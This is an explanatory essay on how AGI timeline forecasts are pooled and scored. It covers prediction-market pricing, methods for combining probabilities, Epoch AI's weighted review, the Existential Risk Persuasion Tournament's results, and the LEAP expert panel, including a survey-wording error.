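Metaculus has two forecast dates for AGI, and prediction markets have several more. Some websites combine forecasts like these into one date. The AGI Timelines Dashboard, from Goodheart Labs, uses questions from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. On 23 May 2026, its median forecast was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043, according to *Timeline* (2026), a running list of predictions about AGI.

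The combined date is probably a little earlier now, because both of Metaculus' AGI medians have moved earlier since June 2026. Only a shift to later dates in the markets would have offset that.

### What the combined date is a date of

The inputs concern quite different events. The readings below come from different days.

| Input | Event | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four fairly modest tests | Median September 2027 |
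| Metaculus, long Turing test | An AI passes a long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Median May 2029 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes four harder tests, including building a model car | Median November 2030 |
| Manifold, *AGI When?* | An AI exists that could pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test | Average 2038, in early 2026 |
| Kalshi, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 44% before 2030 |

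If a dashboard gives five such questions equal weight and averages their probabilities year by year, the resulting curve is a forecast of when one of the five events, picked at random, will happen. The median of that curve needn't be the expected date of any of the five events.

The interval is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose everyone knew that one event would happen in 2028 and another in 2040. The merged forecast would run from 2028 to 2040, even though nobody was uncertain about either date. The sixteen years between 2027 and 2043 likewise reflect both uncertainty about AI and differences between the questions.

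Even the Turing tests may have little to do with when AI will transform the economy, which is what most people want to know. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forum post by a forecasting team, pointed out that judges might still find ways to spot an AI long after that transformation. An AI could also pass the test but have little economic effect, because of regulation or because it cost more than human labour.

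The Kalshi question depends on whether OpenAI announces AGI. *Forecasting AGI* warns that OpenAI might do so to hype its technology, which would make the market's probability too high as a forecast of AGI itself. The probability could also be too low, since another company might reach AGI first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a Kalshi staff member decides whether events meet a market's criteria. For this market, that person might have to decide whether a remark like Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" counts as an announcement.

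### Putting the inputs in the same form

A dashboard has to convert each forecast into a probability for every future year before it can average them. Metaculus already provides a full probability curve, but forecasts from the other two sites take more work to convert.

On Manifold's *AGI When?*, traders buy shares in individual years, and the headline date is the average of those years weighted by their prices. One trader noticed a headline of 2031 when the prices for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. Another explained that a few distant years had pulled the average later. The last option, 2049, also covers every later year. If 10% of the probability is on 2049 but belongs around 2070, the headline is about two years earlier than the true average. Combining the headline with Metaculus forecasts mixes a mean with medians, so it is better to use the prices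 for each year.

Kalshi's market has only a few deadlines. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a copy of the market on a cryptocurrency wallet's site, shows 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The remaining 56% covers every date from 2030 on, as well as the possibility that it never happens. The last two prices imply a chance of about 13% a year. If that rate continues, the median is late 2030 and the 90% point is 2042. If the rate halves after 2029, the median moves by less than a year, to 2031, but the 90% point moves to 2054. The late end of a forecast built from these prices therefore depends almost entirely on the curve chosen to extend them.

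### How a price becomes a probability

A Kalshi contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. At a price of 44 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects to make 16 cents by buying, and someone who thinks it is 30% expects to make money by taking the other side. Their trades move the price until buyers and sellers balance, and people read a price of 44 cents as a 44% chance. Traders who have more money, or are more willing to risk it, have more influence on the price.

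Manifold works in much the same way but uses play money, which it gives to new users. An automatic market maker takes the other side of each trade and raises the price of whatever people buy. Taking part is free, but traders have less reason to be careful because they can lose only their standing on the site.

A bet on a distant event ties up money until it settles, which can distort the price. Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* contrasts prediction markets, where one trader's gain is another's loss, with a diversified portfolio of stocks, which earns about 7% a year on average. Suppose a contract settles in three years and traders could earn 7% a year elsewhere. If they all know the event is impossible, the contract should cost nothing. But at a price of 15 cents, betting against it means paying 85 cents now to get $1 in three years, a return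 of about 5.6% a year. Traders have no financial reason to make that bet until the price is above about 18 cents.

More generally, if the true probability is *p*, the contract settles in *T* years and traders can earn a yearly return *r* elsewhere, the price can sit anywhere between

*p*/(1 + *r*)^*T* and 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*

without giving anyone a reason to correct it. For a true probability of 50% in the same example, that range is 41% to 59%.

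Kalshi now reduces this problem by paying interest on open positions. The rate was initially 4.05%, and Kalshi's help page later listed a variable rate of 3.50%. At 3.50%, a contract on the impossible event in the example could still cost about 10 cents. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem* argues that holding a long-term position is rational only if it earns interest, and notes that Polymarket, a rival exchange, pays interest only on selected markets.

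Fees also leave small errors uncorrected. Kalshi's filing with the US derivatives regulator gave its general trading fee in dollars as 0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*), rounded up to the next cent, where *C* is the number of contracts and *P* the price. A hundred contracts at 44 cents would cost $44 plus a fee of $1.73, so the price has to be wrong by almost two cents before a trader can profit by correcting it. As a share of the money staked, the fee is highest on the cheapest contracts, where it approaches 7%. These are contracts on unlikely events, such as AGI within the next few months. InGame (2026) says that this kind of fee favours contracts priced near 0 or 100, which is true of the fee per contract.

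Forecasting sites can give very different probabilities for nearly the same question, as they did for the bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor. Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil's side 85% in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). The price in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* was 60%, and two other Manifold markets on the bet stood at 52% and 55% at the same time. Buying Yes in the 52% market and No in the 55% market would have been nearly certain to make a profit, but only about 3% after several years. Traders' reluctance to tie up money might even explain the gap with Metaculus. A trader who agrees with the 85%, but expects to make 10% a year on quicker markets, shouldn't pay more than 58% for a bet that settles in four years. The snapshots may also be from different months, and some traders doubt that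 anyone will hold a proper test.

That doubt also affects *AGI When?*. In early 2026 one Manifold trader sold their shares because someone would have to organise the test, and someone would have to build a leading model that would pose as human, which AI companies train their models not to do. The trader expected this to delay any answer by years, whatever happened to AI's abilities.

Thin trading may have distorted the same market's forecast, even though about 1,100 people have traded on it, which is a lot for Manifold. Its headline date was 2032 in an early copy, 2046 in a later one and 2038 in early 2026. If the other years average 2030, traders would have to put about 84% of the probability on 2049 or later to produce an average of 2046. None of the other inputs forecasts AGI nearly that late, so a few careless trades or a display fault seem more likely than a change of opinion. A dashboard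 that reads the price automatically would still include the 2046 figure.

### Three ways to pool probabilities

Suppose three forecasters give AGI by some year a chance of 5%, 30% and 60%. There are three common ways to combine them.

The mean is (5 + 30 + 60)/3 = 31.7%. The median is the middle value, 30%. The geometric mean of odds requires converting each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.053, 0.429 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is 0.323, which converts back to a probability of 0.323/1.323 = 24.4%.

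The rules differ more when the forecasts change. In the third column below, the most sceptical forecaster has cut their forecast from 5% to 0.1%. In the fourth, all three forecasters have seen the same evidence and doubled their original odds.

| Rule | Original forecasts | Sceptic says 0.1% | Everyone's odds double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 31.7% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Median | 30.0% | 30.0% | 46.2% |
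| Geometric mean of odds | 24.4% | 7.9% | 39.3% |

The mean makes most sense when the probabilities come from rival models and you don't know which is right. If one of three models must be correct and you trust them equally, the laws of probability make your overall probability the mean of theirs. A 0.1% estimate from one model then can't outweigh the other two, because that model is probably wrong.

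The median suits open crowds, where some entries may be typing errors or jokes, because it ignores how far extreme answers are from the rest. This also discards useful information when a sceptic has good reasons for an extreme answer.

People defend the geometric mean of odds when each forecaster has weighed all the evidence they know of. Going from 5% to 0.1% cuts the odds about fiftyfold, and a careful forecaster who does so presumably knows something. If shared evidence doubles every forecaster's odds, the pooled odds also double, as they should, whereas the odds implied by the mean probability rise by only two thirds. But a single careless forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast zero.

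### Epoch AI's trust weights

The research group Epoch AI used two of these rules in a review of published timelines. Most of the forecasts it included are from about 2022, so its AGI dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the review shows the choices behind an aggregate unusually clearly. Eight staff members weighted explicit models by how likely they thought it was that the assumptions and method were essentially accurate, and people's overall judgements by how likely they thought the forecasters were to be well calibrated on this problem.

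| Forecast | Type | Average weight | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Model | 0.50 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | Model | 0.28 | 11% |
| Phase transitions | Model | 0.16 | 8% |
| Insights-based model | Model | 0.03 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | Model | 0.03 | 25% |
| Samotsvety | Judgement | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | Judgement | 0.23 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra | Judgement | 0.17 | 60% |
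| Holden Karnofsky | Judgement | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Judgement | 0.08 | 40% |

Of the two models with the most weight, Ajeya Cotra's starts from the amount of computation that brains or evolution needed to produce intelligence, and estimates when AI developers will be able to afford that much. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model ignores such details. It treats AI research since about 1956 as a series of failed attempts, and estimates how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

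Epoch AI took a weighted mean of the models because each rests on different assumptions, with the weight representing the chance that those assumptions are right. For the judgements it used the geometric mean of odds, which it considers best practice for combining forecasts from experts who have already taken everything into account. The models gave a median of 2089 and the judgements 2045. Epoch AI published both results without merging them into one date.

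The combined forecast from the models depends heavily on their weights. Applying the average weights to the table gives about 29% by 2050 (Epoch AI's fitted curves give 27%), and more than 23 of the 29 points come from Cotra's model. One staff member gave that model a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. Their weights would give 41% and 16%, respectively.

Equal weights also rest on a judgement, even if trust weights look arbitrary. Giving Kalshi's question the same weight as each Metaculus question implies that an OpenAI announcement is equally good evidence about AGI. Epoch AI at least published every person's weights, so readers can substitute their own. Its forecasts also define AI in different ways, so it advises extra caution about the totals.

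A forecast can combine several methods without mixing different events. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI will be so good at coding that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They use three methods to estimate how much computing progress this requires, based on the length of coding tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up engineers, and revenue. Each author weights the three methods. All three concern the same milestone, so the combined date at least has a clear meaning.

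### Counting the same opinion twice

Averaging forecasts cancels errors only if the forecasters make different ones, and people who forecast AGI read each other's predictions constantly. The description of the Manifold market *AGI When?* refers traders to a Metaculus question for possible criteria and quotes Metaculus' median of July 2028 for a similar test. A later commenter noted that the two sites' AGI forecasts used to be far apart but now both pointed to 2030, despite different definitions. The two crowds might have reached the same conclusion independently, or one might have copied the other. Another Manifold market (2025) let people bet on whether Metaculus' AGI date, then May 2033, would move to before 2030.

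Epoch AI's inputs overlap as well. Samotsvety's forecasters were selected partly for doing well on Metaculus, and Samotsvety and Metaculus together have 63% of the weight among the judgements. Cotra's model is one input, and Cotra's own forecast, which came from an updated version of that model, is another. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the other half of the table. For the Samotsvety entry, Atkinson had already pooled eight people's forecasts using the geometric mean of odds.

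Averaging forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasts of the same quality. Nobody has measured *ρ* for AGI dates. If it were 0.7, five forecasts would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones and a hundred to about 1.4, so adding more websites would barely help.

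Readers can add to the double counting. *Timeline* lists Metaculus' two AGI dates and Goodheart Labs' aggregate on separate rows, beside the forecasts of company leaders and researchers. A reader who skims several forecasts around 2030 may mistake them for independent evidence, although the aggregate already includes Metaculus.

### Following the date over time

The best argument for a dashboard is that it applies the same method every day. If the questions' wording makes the date a year or two too early, it probably did so by a similar amount last month, so a change in the date can still be informative. Epoch AI recorded Metaculus' median for general AI as 2039 in October 2022, and the newest snapshot puts it at November 2030. That is a large change of opinion, even if one doubts the question's model car requirement. Including several sites also reduces the effect of an odd rule in one question,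 such as the one about *Montezuma's Revenge*, on the combined date.

Small movements are harder to interpret. If a dashboard averaged five headline dates, the difference between 2032 and 2046 on Manifold would move the result by almost three years. Averaging the probabilities instead and taking the median of the combined curve usually makes such jumps smaller.

The first question to resolve will also cause a problem. Suppose five questions have medians of 2027, 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2033, which average 2030. If an AI passes the first test in 2027, the dashboard drops that question and the other forecasts stay the same, the combined AGI date moves nine months later even though AI has just reached a milestone.

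## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Nobody can grade the AGI dates on these dashboards yet, because the questions are still open. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included many questions with closer deadlines, which superforecasters and domain experts answered. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, held the tournament from June to October 2022. Its main subject was the chance that AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change would kill a large part or all of humanity by 2100. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that many people had been relying on the personal estimates of one philosopher, Toby Ord, because nobody had systematically surveyed a large group.

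### Four months of forecasts and arguments

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. They were willing to spend four months on the project and were perhaps younger than the usual expert, and some had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about extinction is common. Some superforecasters declined to take part, including three who told Karger that they thought the risks weren't real and would rather do something else.

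The institute counts 172 questions, while Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, counts 59, probably because many questions asked about several dates. Everyone forecast the main risks, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
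3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

The organisers wanted participants to persuade one another, whereas RAND's Delphi studies had kept experts apart to prevent this. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners got cash prizes. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and together wrote more than five million words.

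The experts and superforecasters changed each other's minds very little. At the start, the AI experts gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger puts little weight on even this change, since news during the tournament could have caused it. Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, which also makes it harder to compare the start with the end.

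### Reciprocal scoring

The institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-range forecasts, using a proper scoring rule. Few people would work harder today for a small bonus in 2100, so for questions about the years after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting another skilled group's forecasts. Participants gave their own forecasts and then predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts.

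Reciprocal scoring could easily reward lazy guessing. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can write down 0, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or do serious modelling and get 500 million. They win a prize only if all three answers match, so they could all write 0 and win. But if one of them always does the modelling, and the other two know that somebody will, those two can win only by doing the modelling too.

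The argument depends on careful people reaching the same answer. This is a strong assumption for AI risk, because two groups of careful people disagreed widely after four months of discussion.

Some experimental evidence supports the method. Karger and his colleagues randomly divided about 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-range questions. One group had no reward for accuracy, one earned money for being close to the truth, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups with rewards were about equally accurate, and both beat the group without. This shows that the method can get people to make an effort on short-range questions, but the experiment didn't test whether the superforecasters they are trying to match will be right about 2100.

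Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to leave out anything they know that the other group doesn't. The 2021 paper's remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But large teams don't help if the whole group makes the same mistake. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If the institute had rewarded people for predicting the superforecasters' answer to that question, someone who believed the chance was 30% would still have scored best by answering 2.3%.

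Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that the method is only a "silver standard". They propose trusting it only where it shows statistical value, for instance by reducing noise or predicting verifiable outcomes.

The superforecasters scored better than the experts on this measure, and within both groups, people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. These scores may not be a good reason to trust the lower estimates, though. Hadshar (2023) points out that the superforecasters' whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The institute's main results, including the extinction estimates above, are participants' own forecasts, which earned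 no reward.

### Too low on AI, too high on climate technology

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results. Three of these results are benchmark scores: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions also used in Metaculus' criteria for general AI) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages).

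| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On the olympiad question, the experts' forecast was close to the 8% in Christiano's bet. The Brier scores are 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, and the difference looks small because both are near the worst possible score of 1. The log scores, −2.45 and −3.77, are further apart because the experts had given the event almost four times the probability.

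These are only four outcomes, and they are closely related. Three are test scores for language models, two are about mathematics, and faster progress in general would have raised all of them. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would equal that of the least likely outcome, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The actual chance implied by each group's forecasts is somewhere between these two figures. The experts may therefore have been surprised by a single, fairly unlikely development that affected all four outcomes.

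Four related questions can't settle much between people who disagree about the pace of AI. The forecasters also stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the results don't show how quickly either group would have corrected itself. Vox called the institute's work one of the most promising ways to adjudicate such disagreements, and that may be true in the long run.

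Forecasts of spending on AI were low too. The superforecasters expected developers to spend $35 million on the largest training run by 2024, and the experts expected about $65 million. In September 2024 Karger thought both figures would prove too low, especially the superforecasters'. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the superforecasters' range for annual growth in spending, 6.4% to 11%, with Epoch AI's range of 34% to 91%. Over eight years, spending slightly more than doubles at 11% a year and grows tenfold at 34%.

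On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake, and the experts made the larger one.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

In both fields, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did. The two fields had different experts, since the institute counts people as domain experts only on questions in their own field. People who expect a lot from a technology may be more likely to work on it, as AI Impacts suggested about AGI researchers. If so, the AI experts' forecasts could have been better partly because of a bias toward expecting progress that happened to match the outcomes. Their knowledge of the field would explain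 the result equally well, and the settled questions aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### Accuracy across all the settled questions

Domain experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the AI benchmarks, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

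Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them around the 3rd percentile. They were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, so lack of education doesn't explain the gap. But they answered a survey, while the participants had months to do research, teammates to correct them and bonuses for accuracy, so effort could account for much of the difference.

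The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. But a median can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes, such as underestimating AI progress.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecasts did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and they didn't beat the trend rule. This fits Fye and colleagues' finding that quantitative methods tend to beat opinion.

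The institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The "no change" rule has a big advantage on such events. If each event has a 2% chance, a forecaster who says 0% will be ahead of one who says 2% until one of the events happens, even though 2% has the better expected Brier score (0.0196 versus 0.02, where lower is better). It would take almost 800 independent questions of this kind for the average gap between their scores to reach twice its standard error.

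The rule does terribly when something new happens. It would have given AI no chance of winning a gold medal at the olympiad, for a Brier score of 1. Likewise, someone who says every year that AGI won't arrive within the next twelve months will have a perfect record until it arrives. The results are a good reason to start from the trend when forecasting something like the cost of hydrogen, but they give little reason to apply the same rule to AGI, which has no yearly figures to extend.

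### Why accuracy didn't track beliefs about risk

The institute had hoped that the short-range results would help people decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. The AI experts, for example, put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, while the superforecasters put it at 2.13%. But when the institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks, all the correlations were close to zero.

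Participants who disagreed about the risk from AI by 2100 mostly agreed about the next few years. Karger and his colleagues compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-range questions on which their median forecasts differed much. When both groups make the same forecast, the outcome can't show which is more accurate.

Participants also disagreed about things that benchmarks don't measure, so someone who predicts test scores well could still be wrong about them. Both the AI experts and the superforecasters expected AI to become very capable. The experts thought it would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters thought by 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave less than 3%. Participants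 who were less worried about extinction were more confident that governments would regulate dangerous systems, that developers would get AI to act in line with human values, and that people would choose not to use risky systems.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation. On their account, people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. But someone who sincerely expects AI progress to accelerate would show the same pattern, because small differences now would become huge later. The strongest believers also overestimated how worried others were about the long run, which a belief in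 acceleration doesn't explain.

A follow-up project by the Forecasting Research Institute makes it seem less likely that people disagreed only because they hadn't argued for long enough. It brought together 22 people from opposite sides of the debate. One side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. According to Karger, they could expect the best question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Yet both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100.

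The near-zero correlations count against the claim that good forecasters are reliably less worried about extinction, or reliably more worried, but they can't rule out a weak relationship. With about 170 people, a correlation below roughly 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero, and noisy accuracy scores would make a real correlation look smaller than it is. The scores also cover every subject, so a wrong forecast about hydrogen could lower someone's score. On the AI questions alone, the experts were more accurate and more worried than the superforecasters, but this is a single comparison of two groups on four closely related outcomes. Karger also warns against assuming that the true risk lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be wrong in the same direction.

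### Questions due in 2030

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the median forecasts:

| Group | Number of forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

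Letting Bostrom decide whether AGI exists avoids having to define it, but forecasters then have to guess his standards as well as the pace of AI. If he says yes by 2030, the Brier scores will be 0.83 for the experts and 0.98 for the superforecasters. If he doesn't, they will be 0.008 and 0.0001, a difference too small to show much about which group understood AI better. The experts' forecast also comes from only five people.

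Participants' answers also depended heavily on the question. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey used a stricter definition of AGI, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as profoundly, which may explain some of the difference. Other answers were inconsistent with each other. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would by 2100.

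In another question, participants forecast when the first "advanced AI" would be publicly known. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. These criteria may cause the same problem as in the Metaculus questions. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, while the AI experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100.

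Other questions due in 2030 should be easier to settle, because they depend on figures that governments and other bodies already collect. These figures include American spending on computer research, the share of people in the labour force in rich countries, the share of the American economy from software and information services, and the global surface temperature.

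## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded what its participants believed in 2022. The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to track how such beliefs change. About once a month, in rounds called waves, the institute sends the same people five or six forecasting questions, and it plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves, in which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public took part.

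### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it recruited from four fields.

| Field | Experts | Where the institute looked |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76 | Most-cited AI authors, and authors of top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry | 76 | Contributors to leading models, and staff of heavily funded AI companies |
| Economics | 68 | Most-cited authors on AI and technology, members of an existing panel of economists, and people at conferences on AI |
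| Policy | 119 | Research staff at think tanks and similar bodies |

It also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined, and let invitees recommend others. This is a wider group than the published researchers whom AI Impacts surveys.

The institute's lists for the four fields held about 4,000 names, and about 280 of those people (7%) completed a survey. In industry, 57 out of 1,640 did. Joining means agreeing to years of monthly surveys, so a lower response rate than AI Impacts' 15% is not surprising, but the lower rate leaves more room for selection effects.

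Murphy and colleagues found two clear differences between the experts they invited and the ones who answered. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the invitees and 28% of the respondents, while employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the invitees and only 8% of the respondents. The institute corrects for this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling that adjusts people's weights until the sample matches the target group on traits such as age, education and employer. Raking brought the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and the share from the labs to 16%, and the main results hardly changed. This is more reassuring about effective altruism than about the labs, because raking gives the lab employees who answered about double weight, and those with time for a monthly survey may not think like their colleagues.

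Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. But the typical superforecaster spends 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public. The public sample consists largely of people who were especially engaged in the institute's earlier studies, so they are probably more attentive than the average American, even after reweighting. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third.

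### Questions and scoring

The institute takes ideas from papers, prediction sites, public statements by AI leaders and the panelists themselves, and turns them into questions with written resolution criteria. It usually supplies past figures as a starting point. Even so, Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because so many people had misunderstood it.

Panelists give a probability for an event and usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for a quantity. When asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, the experts gave median answers of 9%, 18% and 28%.

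The institute pays prizes for accuracy, using proper scoring rules. Under a standard proper rule for percentiles, a forecaster whose 75th percentile is *q* receives a penalty of 0.75(*x* − *q*) if the outcome *x* is higher than *q* and 0.25(*q* − *x*) if it is lower. The penalty for guessing too low is three times the penalty for guessing too high by the same amount, so the forecaster's best answer is the number they think the outcome has a 75% chance of falling below.

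Because each expert gives three numbers, the institute can also split the spread of opinion into two parts. It fits a curve to each expert's answers and pools the curves. The variance of the pooled curve equals the average variance of the individual curves, which measures how unsure each expert is, plus the variance of their means, which measures how much the experts disagree. Across all such questions, the two parts were almost equal, at 49% and 51%. So if the experts all agreed on the most likely outcome, about half of the variance would remain.

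Because LEAP repeats its survey, researchers can compare the same person's answers over time, which Metaculus' community date doesn't allow. Panelists also see each other's results and, as questions resolve, their own accuracy. Over three years the institute should also collect many more resolved questions than the tournament has so far, allowing a better test of whether accurate short-range forecasters hold different views about the long run.

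### Predicting what the panel will say

The institute uses a panel vote to resolve questions that no official statistic will settle, such as whether AI progress has been fast. On these questions, forecasters predict what LEAP's own panelists will say at a later date.

The panel's first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. Forecasters predicted what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. On average, experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

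The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that nobody had asked the experts for that probability. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, Bouchard compared the mistake to misreading an election forecast. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

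The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that the report had mixed up:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked the last of these questions. A footnote described the second instead, and the main text reported the answers as if the institute had asked the first.

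In titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

An expert asked what share of panelists will choose "rapid" could also answer 36%, but the number would mean something different. Suppose the expert expects the share to be 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each is. That average is 36%, even though the expert doesn't expect the share to be close to 36%. If the institute used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%. The answer to all three questions is 23% only if the expert trusts the panel to be unanimous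 and right.

Someone who expects a few panelists to misjudge the situation should therefore predict a more even split than their own beliefs would suggest. If respondents answered the question as written, the 23% probably overstates how likely the average expert thought rapid progress was. But many people may have answered the simpler question instead, and nobody can now tell which ones did. The item ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, later said that he had misread it.

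The institute corrected its report and launch post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the format, arguing that a direct question couldn't be scored because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger added that a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about everyone else.

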